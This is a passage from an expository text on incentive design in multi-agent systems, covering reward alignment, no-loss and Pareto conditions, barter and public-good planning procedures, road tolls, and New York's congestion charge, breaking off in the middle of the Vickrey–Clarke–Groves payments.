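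Wolpert and Tumer's list of uses also includes road traffic, where they note that the agents are people with relatively inflexible preferences. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert and colleagues liken the bar to electronic commerce, with agents choosing the best markets in which to sell their goods. If each of the 168 agents sold for a different merchant, the 132 merchants whose agents crowded into one market would sell almost nothing, and a good score on the difference reward wouldn't help them.

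These merchants also have a reason to change their software. If one of them reprogrammed an agent to seek its own share, that share would rise from almost nothing to 0.31, and W would fall by only 0.03. If every merchant did the same, the agents would return to 24 in each market and W would fall to 3.08. A designer who can't stop owners from changing their agents' rewards therefore has a reason apart from fairness to care about each owner's stake.

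If one company owned all 168 agents, it would collect the whole 13.24 and have no reason to reprogram any of them. Software agents can act for one owner or for many, and the incentive to reprogram them depends on which it is.

### Recent experiments that report each agent's return

Researchers who train groups of agents often report only the total or average reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also reports what the worst-off agent received in three simulated games. In Clean Up, five agents eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share apple patches that regrow only if some apples are left. In Escape Room, three of five agents must each give up 1 unit of reward to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and receive 10 each.

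The table compares agents that pursue only their own return with agents whose reward also includes the average return of the others. The figures are means over eight training runs.

| Game | What each agent pursues | Total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | own return | 248 | 5.4 |
| Clean Up | own return plus others' average | 1,530 | 0.0 |
| Commons Harvest | own return | 211 | 27.9 |
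| Commons Harvest | own return plus others' average | 657 | 0.6 |
| Escape Room | own return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Escape Room | own return plus others' average | 17 | −1 |

In all three games the total rises and the poorest agent ends up with less. Commons Harvest is the most like the bar. One agent collects about 560 of the 657 apples. The other six average about 16 each, roughly half the average for the self-interested agents. In Clean Up the two poorest agents do 96% of the cleaning, but the poorest agent's loss is small, and the uncertainty in its starting figure of 5.4 is almost as large as the figure itself.

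These results are only indirect evidence about the alignment condition, because adding the others' average to an agent's reward brings it closer to W but doesn't make it equal to W. The rows also come from separate training runs, so they show that the worst position got worse but don't show that any particular agent lost.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested rewards that spread the gains. In Clean Up, they penalised each agent for being ahead of or behind the others, based on its own estimates of how the others were doing. The total was 1,353, about 12% below the highest in the table, but the poorest agent got 252. In Escape Room, they kept a record of returns across episodes and reduced the rewards of agents that had been ahead. The agents then shared the lever, and even the poorest averaged a gain of 1.3. The total fell from 17 to 13 because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.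 With perfect turn-taking, each would have averaged 3.4.

Unequal returns can also come with a low total. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of similar games for testing current frontier models, the models with the lowest returns also had the most unequal ones, although the measure of inequality is less reliable when agents eat few apples. In its river-cleaning game, the agents cleaned at first, but over repeated trials more and more of them left the work to others.

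*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) directly tested whether helping the worst-off agent lowers the total return. It used a ten-agent version of the river game in which each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1. One language model wrote a program to control all ten agents, and a second model repeatedly revised the first model's instructions and tools. The revisions were aimed at raising the total return in some runs and the worst-off agent's return in others.

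When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the program, aiming to maximize the total raised it from 1.93 to 3.20 per time step, but the worst-off agent's return fell from −159 to −211. The resulting programs assigned some agents to clean permanently. Aiming to maximize the worst-off agent's return instead produced programs that rotated the cleaning. That return rose to 290, and the total was 3.16, about 1% lower than when the total was the aim. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the program, the same change of aim lowered the total more, from 3.12 to 2.57. Each of these figures is an average of only two runs.

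Gallego also tried a game in which four agents gather apples and nobody has to clean. In that game, aiming for the highest total return was enough to give all the agents nearly equal returns. He attributes the difference to the burden, which falls on whoever cleans in the river game but is the same for everyone in the gathering game. He cautions that the rotation is a schedule set by one shared program, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. An agent free to pursue its own return could have skipped its turn at cleaning and kept eating apples.

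## The no-loss condition and its variants

In Gallego's river game, an agent loses 1 each time it uses the cleaning beam. When the agents took turns cleaning, even the worst-off agent finished with a high return. This rotation fails the no-loss condition if each agent is checked after every action, but it may pass if they are checked only at the end. Whether an arrangement passes also depends on the baseline for measuring losses, on whether each agent must gain or merely avoid losing, and on whether the check comes before or after the outcome of a risk is known.

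The weakest version requires only that no agent's utility fall. A Pareto improvement also requires that at least one agent gain, and the strict version requires that every agent gain. If Ada gains 2 and Ben gains nothing, the change is a Pareto improvement but fails the strict version. When the agents can make small payments, the difference hardly matters, because Ada can give Ben 0.1 so that both gain. Without payments it can matter a lot, because Ben has no reason to put any effort into helping with the change.

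### At every step or only at the end

Suppose Ada and Ben both start at 5 and go through two changes.

| | Change (Ada, Ben) | Position (Ada, Ben) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5, 5 | 10 |
| After one step | +3, −1 | 8, 4 | 12 |
| After two steps | −1, +3 | 7, 7 | 14 |

Each step makes an agent worse off, so both steps fail a stepwise test, which compares each position with the one before it. The sequence passes an endpoint test, which compares only the last position with the first, because both agents gain 2 overall.

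Another variant requires that no agent ever fall below a fixed baseline, such as their level at the start. The path in the table fails this test because Ben drops to 4. A path from (5, 5) to (8, 6) and then to (7, 7) passes, since neither agent is ever below 5, but it fails the stepwise test because Ada loses 1 in the second step. When the baseline is the start, any path that passes the stepwise test passes the fixed-baseline test, and any path that passes the fixed-baseline test passes the endpoint test. The two examples show that neither implication can be reversed.

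D'Aspremont and Drèze (1979), in *On the stability of dynamic processes in economic theory*, give the stepwise version a formal definition. A process is monotone in the agents' utilities if, for every agent i and any two times t < t′,

uᵢ(x(t′)) ≥ uᵢ(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state at time t.

The case for checking every step is that the process might stop early. Once Ada has reached 8, the second step would lower her to 7, so she will refuse it if she can. If Ben foresees this, he will refuse the first step, and both will stay at 5. An endpoint guarantee therefore helps only if a contract or an authority can hold Ada to the second step. Tulkens and Zamir (1979), in *Surplus-Sharing Local Games in Dynamic Exchange Processes*, similarly justify attention to immediate gains on the grounds that agents who don't know where a process will end may cautiously assume that the next step is the last.

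A binding contract that covers both steps combines them into a single change of (+2, +2), which passes every test. So the changes the stepwise rule forbids depend partly on how much the agents can combine into one step.

### Before or after the uncertainty is resolved

Many agreements raise everyone's expected utility but leave someone worse off once the outcome is known. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 9 tonnes of grain and the other 1, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the tonnes they keep. Without an agreement, the lucky farmer gets a utility of 3 and the unlucky one gets 1, so each expects 2. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each keeps 5 tonnes and gets a utility of about 2.24. Both gain in expectation, but the lucky farmer ends up with less than the 3 they would have had without the agreement.

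Both farmers gain 0.24 ex ante (before the harvest). Ex post (after the harvest), the unlucky farmer has gained 1.24 and the lucky one has lost 0.76. Most insurance has this pattern, since a homeowner whose house never burns down has paid premiums and received no payout. Requiring that no one lose ex post would rule out nearly all risk-sharing agreements.

If an agent cannot lose however things turn out, it cannot lose on average, so the ex post condition implies the ex ante one. The converse fails, as the examples of the farmers and the bar in the worked experiment show. If the agents in the bar experiment had drawn lots once for the 36 quiet places, each would have expected to do better than under the even spread, but after the draw 132 of them would have been left with almost nothing.

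The ex ante condition is less reassuring when people disagree about the odds. Suppose Ada thinks rain is 70% likely, Ben thinks it is 30% likely, and they each bet 1 on the outcome they think more likely. Each expects to gain 0.4. One will lose what the other wins, so the bet passes the ex ante test by their own beliefs but adds nothing to the total.

### How the no-loss condition is related to alignment

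The alignment condition concerns any change in one agent's action that raises its own utility while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The no-loss condition, when applied to these changes, requires that none of them lower any agent's utility.

Suppose that W, like a sum, rises whenever one agent's utility rises and no other agent's falls. The no-loss condition then implies the one-way alignment condition, because whenever the mover gains, nobody else loses, and so W rises. The converse fails, since a move of (+3, −1) raises W but hurts Ben.

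The no-loss condition does not imply the two-way version, which Wolpert and Tumer call factoredness. Suppose one of Ada's actions makes no difference to her and gives Ben 5. She doesn't gain by taking the action or by undoing it, so the no-loss condition doesn't apply to either move. But W changes by 5 while Ada's utility stays the same, so the system isn't factored.

Few real systems could satisfy the no-loss condition for every self-interested move. If Ada could do Ben a favour that raised his payoff by 4 and lowered hers by 1, then withdrawing it would raise her payoff by 1 and lower his by 4. The condition therefore rules out any system in which one agent can help another at a loss to itself. Satisfying the condition also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The earlier game, in which both agents get 10, 5 or 0 together, satisfies it, but they can still get stuck at 5.

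The implication also depends on how W is defined. Wolpert and Tumer suggest that an observer could choose a country's average gross domestic product as W, although the people in the economy do not base their decisions on any such total. Suppose Ada, who is self-employed, starts taking Fridays off. She is happier and no one else is worse off, but output, and therefore W, falls. Her move meets the no-loss condition but breaches the alignment condition.

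Designed rewards can separate the two conditions completely. Suppose a warehouse rewards two programs for the parcels they dispatch, while W is the number that arrive undamaged.

| Program A's move | Rewards (A, B) | W | Alignment condition | No-loss condition, in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up a shared belt | +1, +1 | −5 | breached | met |
| Takes over fragile parcels from B | +1, −1 | +2 | met | breached |

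If each move is the only choice available in its own warehouse, one warehouse meets only the no-loss condition and the other meets only the alignment condition. Neither condition implies the other here, because W doesn't depend on the rewards. If W were the sum of the owners' stakes, and losses were also measured in those stakes, the no-loss condition would imply the alignment condition, because a move that lowers nobody's stake cannot lower the sum, whatever reward led the program to make it.

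The endpoint version does not restrict individual moves. Ada may make a move that leaves her 1 better off and Ben 3 worse off, which violates the alignment condition. If a later change gives Ben 4, both finish 1 ahead, so the endpoint version is satisfied. When W is a sum, the endpoint version ensures only that W finishes no lower than it started.

### Exchange in which no one loses

Economists have studied processes that pass the stepwise test by construction. The oldest is barter, as Francis Edgeworth analysed it. *The Stability of a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1962) describes the version that Hirofumi Uzawa named the Edgeworth process. Traders exchange goods at current prices, so each receives goods worth as much as those it gives up. They trade if and only if some exchange at those prices would benefit at least one of them and hurt none. Meanwhile, prices rise for goods in short supply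 and fall for goods in surplus.

Suppose Ada has 8 apples and 2 loaves, Ben has 2 apples and 8 loaves, and each one's utility is the square root of apples times loaves. Both start with a utility of 4. The table shows two routes they might take.

| | Ada's apples, loaves | Ben's apples, loaves | Utilities (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Route 1: Ada swaps 3 apples for 3 loaves | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
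| Route 2: Ada swaps 1 apple for 2 loaves | 7, 4 | 3, 6 | 5.29, 4.24 |
| Route 2, continued: she swaps 1.5 apples for 1.5 loaves | 5.5, 5.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 4.5 |

Both routes satisfy the stepwise condition and end at an efficient division with a total of 10, but Ada does better on the second because she got a good price early. Depending on the prices along the way, trade could end at any division of the 10 that leaves each of them with at least 4. Uzawa (1989), in *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process*, contrasts this with Léon Walras's process, in which nobody trades until prices have reached their final values. The outcome of Walras's process depends only on what the traders held at the start, while the outcome of Edgeworth's also depends on the route.

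The wrong prices can stop trade. If an apple costs 5 loaves, Ada would like to sell, but Ben values a little extra apple at only 4 loaves per apple, so he wants to sell too. The surplus pushes the price down, and trade can begin when it falls below 4. Negishi explains that in more complicated economies, the proofs that trade reaches an efficient end need further assumptions to ensure that prices move in a helpful direction.

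Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023) recall an earlier investigation by Rockafellar, which found that when people barter one good for another in pairs at given prices, there is no guarantee that every trade raises both parties' utility. For example, suppose Ada has an apple and wants cheese, Ben has bread and wants the apple, and Cy has cheese and wants the bread. Each values their own item at 1, the one they want at 3 and the remaining one at 0. Any swap between two of them leaves one with something useless, so a rule that no one may lose at any step forbids all three swaps, and everyone stays at 1. If all three exchange at once, everyone gets 3. The Edgeworth process allows this because its test applies to the new distribution among all the traders.

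### Planning a public good

Barter doesn't work well for public goods such as flood barriers, which benefit everybody in the area whether or not they have paid. At a 1969 conference in Brussels, Edmond Malinvaud and, independently, Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin presented a procedure for planning such goods in which no participant's utility falls at any point. Economists call it the MDP procedure after the three of them, and Sato (2009) sets it out in *Locally Strategy Proof Planning Procedures as Algorithms and Game Forms*.

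A planner starts with some quantity x of the public good and repeatedly asks each agent how much money, or some other private good, they would give up for a little more of it. Let πᵢ be agent i's answer per unit, and let c be the cost of a unit. The surplus per unit is

S = π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ − c.

The planner expands the public good at the rate S. Agent i pays πᵢ for each extra unit and gets back a fixed share δᵢ of the surplus. The shares add up to 1. The agent's money yᵢ therefore changes at the rate

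dyᵢ/dt = −πᵢS + δᵢS².

If the agents answer truthfully, the extra public good is worth πᵢS to agent i. Adding the change in money gives a net gain of δᵢS², which is never negative because S is squared. If S is negative, the public good costs more than it is worth, so the planner reduces it and refunds the agents, who gain from that too. The payments add up to cS, the cost of the change, so the procedure needs no outside money.

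Sato uses an example with valuations of 2, 3 and 5 and a cost of 3. In the table, the agents have equal shares, and their valuations are assumed to fall in proportion as the public good grows.

| Valuations per unit | Surplus per unit | Net payments per unit | Each agent's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 7 | −0.33, 0.67, 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 0.33, 0.83, 1.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 | 0 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 | 0 |

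At first, the agent with the lowest valuation receives a small payment to accept the expansion. The procedure stops when the valuations add up to the cost. Paul Samuelson had shown that this equality holds at the efficient quantity of a public good. Under the usual assumptions about preferences and costs, the procedure converges to a Pareto efficient outcome that leaves no one worse off than at the start.

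The shares determine which of these outcomes the agents reach. Tulkens and Zamir cite a theorem by Paul Champsaur that every efficient outcome at which no one is below their starting utility can be reached with some fixed set of shares. A planner can therefore choose shares that favour the poor when dividing the gains, but no choice of shares can make those who began with a lot worse off than they started.

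Tulkens and Zamir apply the same idea to the exchange of private goods. If Ada would give 3 loaves for an apple and Ben would give up an apple for 1 loaf, moving an apple from Ben to Ada creates a surplus of 2 loaves to divide. Tulkens and Zamir consider letting the agents bargain over the shares at each step, so that no group would do better at that moment by trading on its own. The process still raises everyone's utility and ends at an efficient outcome. But in general some group could have reached a better final outcome by trading only among themselves from the start.

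An agent who answers the planner truthfully never loses, whatever the others report, because his net gain is still δᵢS², with S calculated from the reports. But he may gain more by lying. In Sato's example, each agent's utility, measured in money, rises at a rate of 16.3 when all answer honestly. If the third agent claims a valuation of 3.25 instead of 5, his own rate rises to 18.4 and the other two agents' rates fall to 9.2 each. Everyone still gains, so the stepwise condition holds, but the total rises at about 37 instead of 49.

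In 1981 Y. Fujigaki and Sato changed the speed of adjustment so that honest reporting is best for agents who consider only their immediate gain. With three agents, the public good grows at the rate S² when S is positive. This requires equal shares, so the planner can no longer steer the outcome. Sato also proves that two agents who coordinate their reports can still manipulate any procedure of this kind.

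Some planning processes guarantee only that the total rises. D'Aspremont and Drèze contrast the MDP and Edgeworth processes, which are monotone in each agent's utility, with one by Geoffrey Heal that is monotone only in the planner's objective. Under Heal's process, an agent can lose at any step as long as the planner's objective rises.

### Continual improvement through taxes and subsidies

Both the Edgeworth process and the MDP procedure prescribe which exchanges agents make. A regulator often can't prescribe actions and has to influence agents who choose for themselves. Yan and Hayakawa (2024), in *Pareto-Improving Incentive Mechanism for Noncooperative Dynamical Systems Under Sustainable Budget Constraint*, consider agents who keep adjusting their actions in whatever direction raises their own payoff. A manager taxes some of them and uses the money to subsidise others. The aim is continual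 Pareto improvement, in which payoffs after taxes and subsidies improve along the whole path without any agent losing.

Transfers alone cannot ensure that no agent loses. Taxes and subsidies that cancel out exactly leave the total unchanged, so if the agents' payoffs change by (+1, −3), at least one agent must still lose after the transfers. The manager must therefore also use the taxes to discourage moves that lower the total. Yan and Hayakawa find a close connection between paths of continual improvement and reshaping the payoffs into those of a potential game.

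Under certain conditions, the agents approach the state that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. The weights depend on each agent's priority and on the initial state, so the starting point again affects where the agents finish.

Even if an agent's payoff never falls under a scheme, it can end up lower than it would have been without the scheme. Suppose that two firms start with payoffs of (2, 2) and would reach (6, 3) if left alone. A scheme that raises both payoffs steadily to (5, 5) passes the stepwise test but leaves the first firm 1 worse off. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) raise this limitation of the earlier mechanism in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, and warn that companies may leave a market if a scheme lowers their final payoffs. Their mechanism guarantees that no agent finishes below a chosen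 baseline, which can be its payoff at the equilibrium without regulation.

### What the stepwise rule costs

A stepwise rule can prevent agents from reaching a much higher total. Suppose Ada and Ben are at (9, 1) and can move to (10, 2) or to (8, 8). The rule permits only the move to (10, 2), which raises the total from 10 to 12. From there, it bars the move to (8, 8), where the total is 16, because Ada would lose 2. The agents stop at (10, 2), which is Pareto efficient because neither alternative helps one of them without hurting the other.

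The result depends on the starting point. From (7, 1), the agents could make either move. If they went to (8, 8), they would stay there, because Ben would lose 6 by moving to (10, 2). If they went to (10, 2), they would stay there with a total of 12. The rule thus protects whatever advantage an agent already has, which is the main complaint of those who think it gives the status quo too much weight.

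A rule that checks only the endpoint would still forbid the move from (9, 1) to (8, 8), because Ada would finish 1 below her start. It would allow the two steps in the earlier example, which together take both agents from 5 to 7 but which the stepwise rule blocked. The ex ante version allows a coin toss between (10, 2) and (8, 8), because Ada's expected utility stays at 9 while Ben's rises from 1 to 5.

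If the agents can transfer utility, Ben can compensate Ada for moving to (8, 8), but the amount depends on when he does it. At (9, 1) he would have to give her at least 1, leaving them at (9, 7). Once they have moved to (10, 2), he would have to give her at least 2, leaving them at (10, 6). Under the stepwise rule, every gain Ada makes raises her baseline, so the longer Ben waits, the more he has to give her to make up for a change that would leave her worse off.

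## Tolls and taxes that align incentives and still leave people worse off

The MDP procedure returns the whole surplus to the people taking part, so none of them loses. Many other schemes that correct incentives collect money without specifying who gets it back. A road toll can make every driver take account of the delay they cause and still leave all of them worse off than they were without it. Whether they lose depends largely on what happens to the revenue.

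### A toll on one of two roads

Suppose 1,200 drivers travel between two towns every morning. The old road always takes 70 minutes. The new road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, so each extra driver adds 0.05 minutes to the trip of every other driver on that road. Even with all 1,200 drivers on it, the new road takes only 60 minutes, so they all use it.

The average travel time is

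70(1 − x) + 60x·x = 70 − 70x + 60x²,

which is lowest when 120x = 70, or x = 7/12. At that point 700 drivers use the new road, which takes 35 minutes, and 500 use the old one. The average falls from 60 minutes to about 49.6.

Drivers left to themselves won't keep to this division. Anyone who moves from the old road to the new one saves almost 35 minutes and delays 700 others by 0.05 minutes each, or 35 minutes in all. As more drivers switch, each saves less and delays more people, but they keep switching until the old road is empty.

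In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou suggested charging people for such effects. Wolitzky's general rule for roads sets the toll equal to the number of drivers on the road in the best arrangement, multiplied by the delay that one more driver would cause each of them. Here that is 700 × 0.05, so the toll is an amount of money worth 35 minutes. A driver on the new road now travels for 35 minutes and pays a toll worth another 35. The total matches the 70 minutes on the old road, so nobody gains by switching.

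This toll meets the alignment condition however traffic is divided. A driver who moves to the new road gains 35 − 60x minutes after paying the toll, while total travel time falls by twice that, 70 − 120x minutes, so the driver's gain and the total saving always have the same sign.

| | Average travel time | Cost to each driver, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 60 | 60 |
| Toll, no refund | 49.6 | 70 |
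| Toll, revenue refunded equally | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Without a refund, the toll leaves every driver 10 minutes worse off, even though the average journey is over 10 minutes shorter. The whole gain is in the revenue, which is worth 24,500 minutes, or 20.4 per driver. If the authority refunds it equally, everyone's cost falls to 49.6 minutes. Refunding 10 minutes' worth to each driver would make up their loss, so the authority could keep just over half the revenue without leaving any driver worse off.

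A lower toll would still leave drivers worse off. A toll worth less than 10 minutes changes nobody's route and only costs drivers money. At 10 or above, drivers leave the new road until travel time and toll add up to 70 again. Revenue is highest at 35, so in this example an authority maximizing revenue would choose the same toll as one minimizing travel time.

The refund doesn't change the toll's effect on which road drivers choose, because a driver receives the same amount on either road. But enough of the revenue has to go to the drivers to leave them no worse off. If the authority shared it equally among the 1,200 drivers and 1,800 residents who never drive, each person would get about 8.2 minutes' worth, and every driver would still be 1.8 minutes worse off.

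The size of the loss also depends on how long the alternative road takes. In Wolitzky's version of the example, the uncongested road takes exactly as long as the congestible road does when everyone uses it. The toll therefore leaves drivers as well off as before, and any refund makes them better off.

### When drivers get no refund

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, study how tolls affect drivers who never get the money back. In their model, a very large number of drivers travel between the same two points, and both delay and tolls count as costs. They prove that if the delay on every road has the form ax + b, charging drivers for the delay they impose on others never lowers the drivers' total cost.

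On a road with a delay of ax + b, the toll is ax, so each driver bears 2ax + b, as if congestion built up twice as fast. With tolls, half the traffic would therefore bear the same cost per driver as all the traffic bears without them. Adding the other half cannot lower that cost, so drivers bear at least as much with tolls as without them. In the two-road example, 600 drivers on the road where delay plus toll is 120x would each bear a cost of 60 minutes, the same as without tolls. Adding the other 600 raises the cost to 70.

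Other tolls can help drivers even without a refund. In the earlier example of Braess's paradox, a toll worth 3 on the new link would keep all six drivers off it. Each journey would take 83 again instead of 92, and nobody would pay the toll. In Cole and colleagues' version of the paradox, charging drivers for the delay they impose cuts the journey from 2 units to 1.5, but everyone then pays a toll of 0.5, which cancels the gain.

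For linear delays, Cole and colleagues prove that no set of tolls can help drivers more than closing some of the roads, and that the biggest possible saving is a quarter of the original cost. They also show that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method of setting tolls can guarantee a result closer to the best possible than charging no tolls does in the worst case.

### Drivers who value time differently

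These calculations treat a minute as worth the same to everyone. Suppose 600 of the 1,200 drivers value a minute at 50p and the other 600 at 10p. To keep 700 drivers on the new road, the toll has to be £3.50, because 100 of them value a minute at 10p and save 35 minutes compared with the old road. Refunding the revenue equally gives each of the 1,200 drivers £2.04.

| Drivers | Change in travel time | Net effect before refund | Net effect after refund |
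|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at 50p a minute, new road | 25 minutes saved | +£9.00 | +£11.04 |
| 100 at 10p a minute, new road | 25 minutes saved | −£1.00 | +£1.04 |
| 500 at 10p a minute, old road | 10 minutes lost | −£1.00 | +£1.04 |

Before any refund, the toll now leaves drivers with valuable time better off and everyone else £1 worse off. Drivers with valuable time gain because the price they pay for a fast journey is set by people who care less about speed.

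The outcome with the lowest total travel time is also no longer the best in money terms. If the 100 drivers at 10p moved to the old road, total travel time would rise by 500 minutes, but the net value of the time saved would rise by £1,150, because the 600 who remained would each save another 5 minutes. A designer must decide whether W measures minutes or what people would pay to save them.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, explain that earlier methods for mixed populations charged different drivers different tolls on the same road, so an authority would have to know how each passing driver values time. They prove that one toll per road can minimise total delay, provided that every driver minds paying at least a little. If there are finitely many types of driver and delays grow at a constant or increasing rate, a planner can efficiently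 compute such tolls and choose the set that costs drivers least.

Refunds are harder to design because, as Cole and colleagues point out, refunds meant to cancel the burden of the tolls must differ between people who trade off time and money differently. An equal refund happens to leave everyone ahead on these two roads. On a larger network, a planner would need to know how each person values time to be sure of that, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their losses to get a bigger refund.

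Without refunds, tolls that minimise delay are usually expensive for drivers. Cole and colleagues looked for populations in which the total cost, including tolls, would stay within some fixed multiple of the delay on every possible network. They found that this requires a population with no upper limit on how reluctant drivers are to pay, which rules out any population with finitely many types of driver.

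### Tolls that help drivers before any refund

People often object to tolls because they believe tolls hurt many road users. *HOT Lanes* (Hall, 2020) quotes Small, Winston and Yan, who wrote in 2005 that theoretically ideal tolls have very unequal direct effects on people's welfare. Jonathan Hall, an economist at the University of Toronto, has looked for tolls that avoid this by charging for only some of a highway's lanes.

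His argument relies on an effect that the formula 60x leaves out. Hall (2018), in *Dynamic Congestion Pricing*, explains that an extra driver can both lengthen the queue and reduce the rate at which cars get through. On Interstate 805 in San Diego, the flow at one bottleneck regularly falls by 12% once a queue forms. A toll that prevents the queue therefore lets more cars through the same lane.

Suppose each of two lanes carries 50 cars a minute when traffic flows freely and 44 once a queue has formed. If both lanes queue, 8,800 cars need 100 minutes to get through. If a toll keeps one lane full but prevents a queue there, the two lanes carry 94 cars a minute and all the cars get through in under 94 minutes. Drivers in the untolled lane can then spend less time queueing too.

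UTTRI's *Congestion pricing*, a University of Toronto summary of one of Hall's papers, lists the conditions: the toll must vary over time, it must often cover only some of the lanes, and some rich drivers must be using the road at the peak of rush hour. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, note that toll lanes may increase congestion in the free lanes beside them, which would hurt drivers who don't pay. This happens if the toll pushes more cars into the free lanes than the extra flow takes out.

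Hall (2021), in *Can Tolling Help Everyone?*, used survey and travel-time data with a model of congestion to estimate these effects. According to Hall's summary of the research, tolling all the lanes would raise social welfare by $2,400 per road user per year but would cost some users $2,390 each. Tolling half the lanes would leave no one worse off and still raise welfare by $1,740. Meeting the no-loss condition would therefore reduce the gain by $660 per user, or just over a quarter. Hall argues that the smaller gain is worth accepting if it overcomes political opposition to tolls.

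These are estimates from a model. Hall extends them to other American cities by assuming that travellers everywhere have the same preferences, and arrives at a national gain of over $30 billion a year.

### New York's congestion charge

New York has charged vehicles for entering Manhattan south of 60th Street since 5 January 2025. Cook and colleagues report that a passenger car with an electronic tag pays $9 a day at peak times (5am to 9pm on weekdays and 9am to 9pm on weekends) and 75% less overnight. Trucks and buses pay between $14.40 and $21.60. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50. Low-income residents can get half off after their first ten trips in a month. The charge for cars is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

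To separate the effect of the charge from seasonal changes, Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to compare speeds in New York with a weighted mix of speeds in other American cities. After two months, they estimated that traffic in the zone was 15% faster. The revised version of the study, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), puts the increase at 11%. It also reports faster traffic outside the zone, especially on roads leading to it, and little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of visitors.

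Draft slides from the same project, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues), estimate which people in private cars gained and which lost. The estimates are based on data up to June 2025 and a value of time of $40 an hour, and they exclude any benefit from spending the revenue.

| Private car trips | Trips per day | Hours saved per day | Net effect per day |
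|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 274,000 | 12,780 | −$1.7 million |
| Not charged | 27.3 million | 89,930 | +$3.6 million |

A charged trip is under 3 minutes faster but costs an average of $7.90, so the driver ends up about $6 worse off. An uncharged trip is about 12 seconds faster on average, which is worth 13 cents. Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs* gives a saving of about eight seconds. Either saving is tiny, but there are about a hundred times as many uncharged trips as charged ones.

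According to one version of the abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues), a driver entering the zone breaks even only if an hour of their time is worth $169. Another version gives $153. Most people who still drive in therefore probably lose on those trips, before counting anything they get from the revenue. The same person may gain on other trips, so counting losing trips doesn't show how many people lose overall. The calculation also leaves out drivers who have given up the trip, who avoid the charge but lose whatever the trip was worth to them beyond its old cost.

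Drivers as a whole gain about $1.9 million a day before anyone spends the revenue, whereas in the two-road example the entire gain was in the revenue. Two features of New York help explain the difference. The charge covers only about 1% of private car trips, while the faster traffic benefits many of the rest. Cook and colleagues also find that on many roads, traffic was at a level where removing a few cars speeds it up a great deal, whereas delays in Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden's proof are linear.

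Taxi and ride-hailing passengers did slightly better than drivers. By the slides' estimates, their charged trips cost about $1 more but saved enough time to leave them $113,100 a day better off in total, or about 35 cents a trip. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) criticise this difference as unfair and as a weakness in the design. Private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone, so a charge that falls mainly on them leaves much of the congestion in place. Under the alignment condition, a taxi trip should carry the same charge as a private trip that causes as much delay. A daily entry fee also does not discourage extra driving by someone who has already paid.

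The evidence on poorer residents is mostly about speeds rather than net gains. In the early data, Cook and colleagues found that trips into the zone from neighbourhoods at every income level became 8–9% faster. A summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025) reports that, if anything, speeds improved most in the poorest fifth of areas. But people who pay the same $9 and save the same amount of time don't necessarily gain equally, because some value an hour less in money than others do. Traffic within the Bronx slowed by 2.5% in the early data, but the later slides report higher speeds there too.

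Some of the gains go to people who weren't driving. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares ambulance journeys on either side of the 60th Street boundary and estimates that the charge cut their travel times by 63–70 seconds, or about 5–6%. The effect was hard to isolate because the fire department had also told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital.

The tolls on private cars come to about $2.2 million a day, which is more than those drivers lose. New York doesn't return this money to them in cash. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority expects to put about $15 billion from the charge into subways, buses and commuter rail. That compensates a driver who can switch to a better train, but does little for one who can't. Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, describe the distribution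 of gains and losses as understudied. They model which groups and regions the charge affects most, and how better public transport could make up for the losses.

### Charging agents for the effect of what they report

An authority can calculate the toll on the new road from traffic counts and the time the road takes. Other decisions depend on facts only the agents know, such as how much each resident would gain or lose from a new sports ground. If the organiser asks them, supporters have a reason to exaggerate their gains and opponents their losses. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 described payments that remove this incentive, extending an idea William Vickrey had applied to auctions. Wolitzky cites the resulting Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions as a more general use of the principle behind the road toll.

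Each agent reports a value in money for every option. Let vⱼ(d) be the value that agent j reports for option d. The organiser chooses the option d* with the highest sum of reports, and then pays agent i the sum of the other agents' reported values for d*, minus a term hᵢ:

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d*) − hᵢ.

The term hᵢ can be anything that depends only on what the others report. If agent i's true value for the chosen option is uᵢ(d*), its position after the payment is

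uᵢ(d*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d*) − hᵢ.

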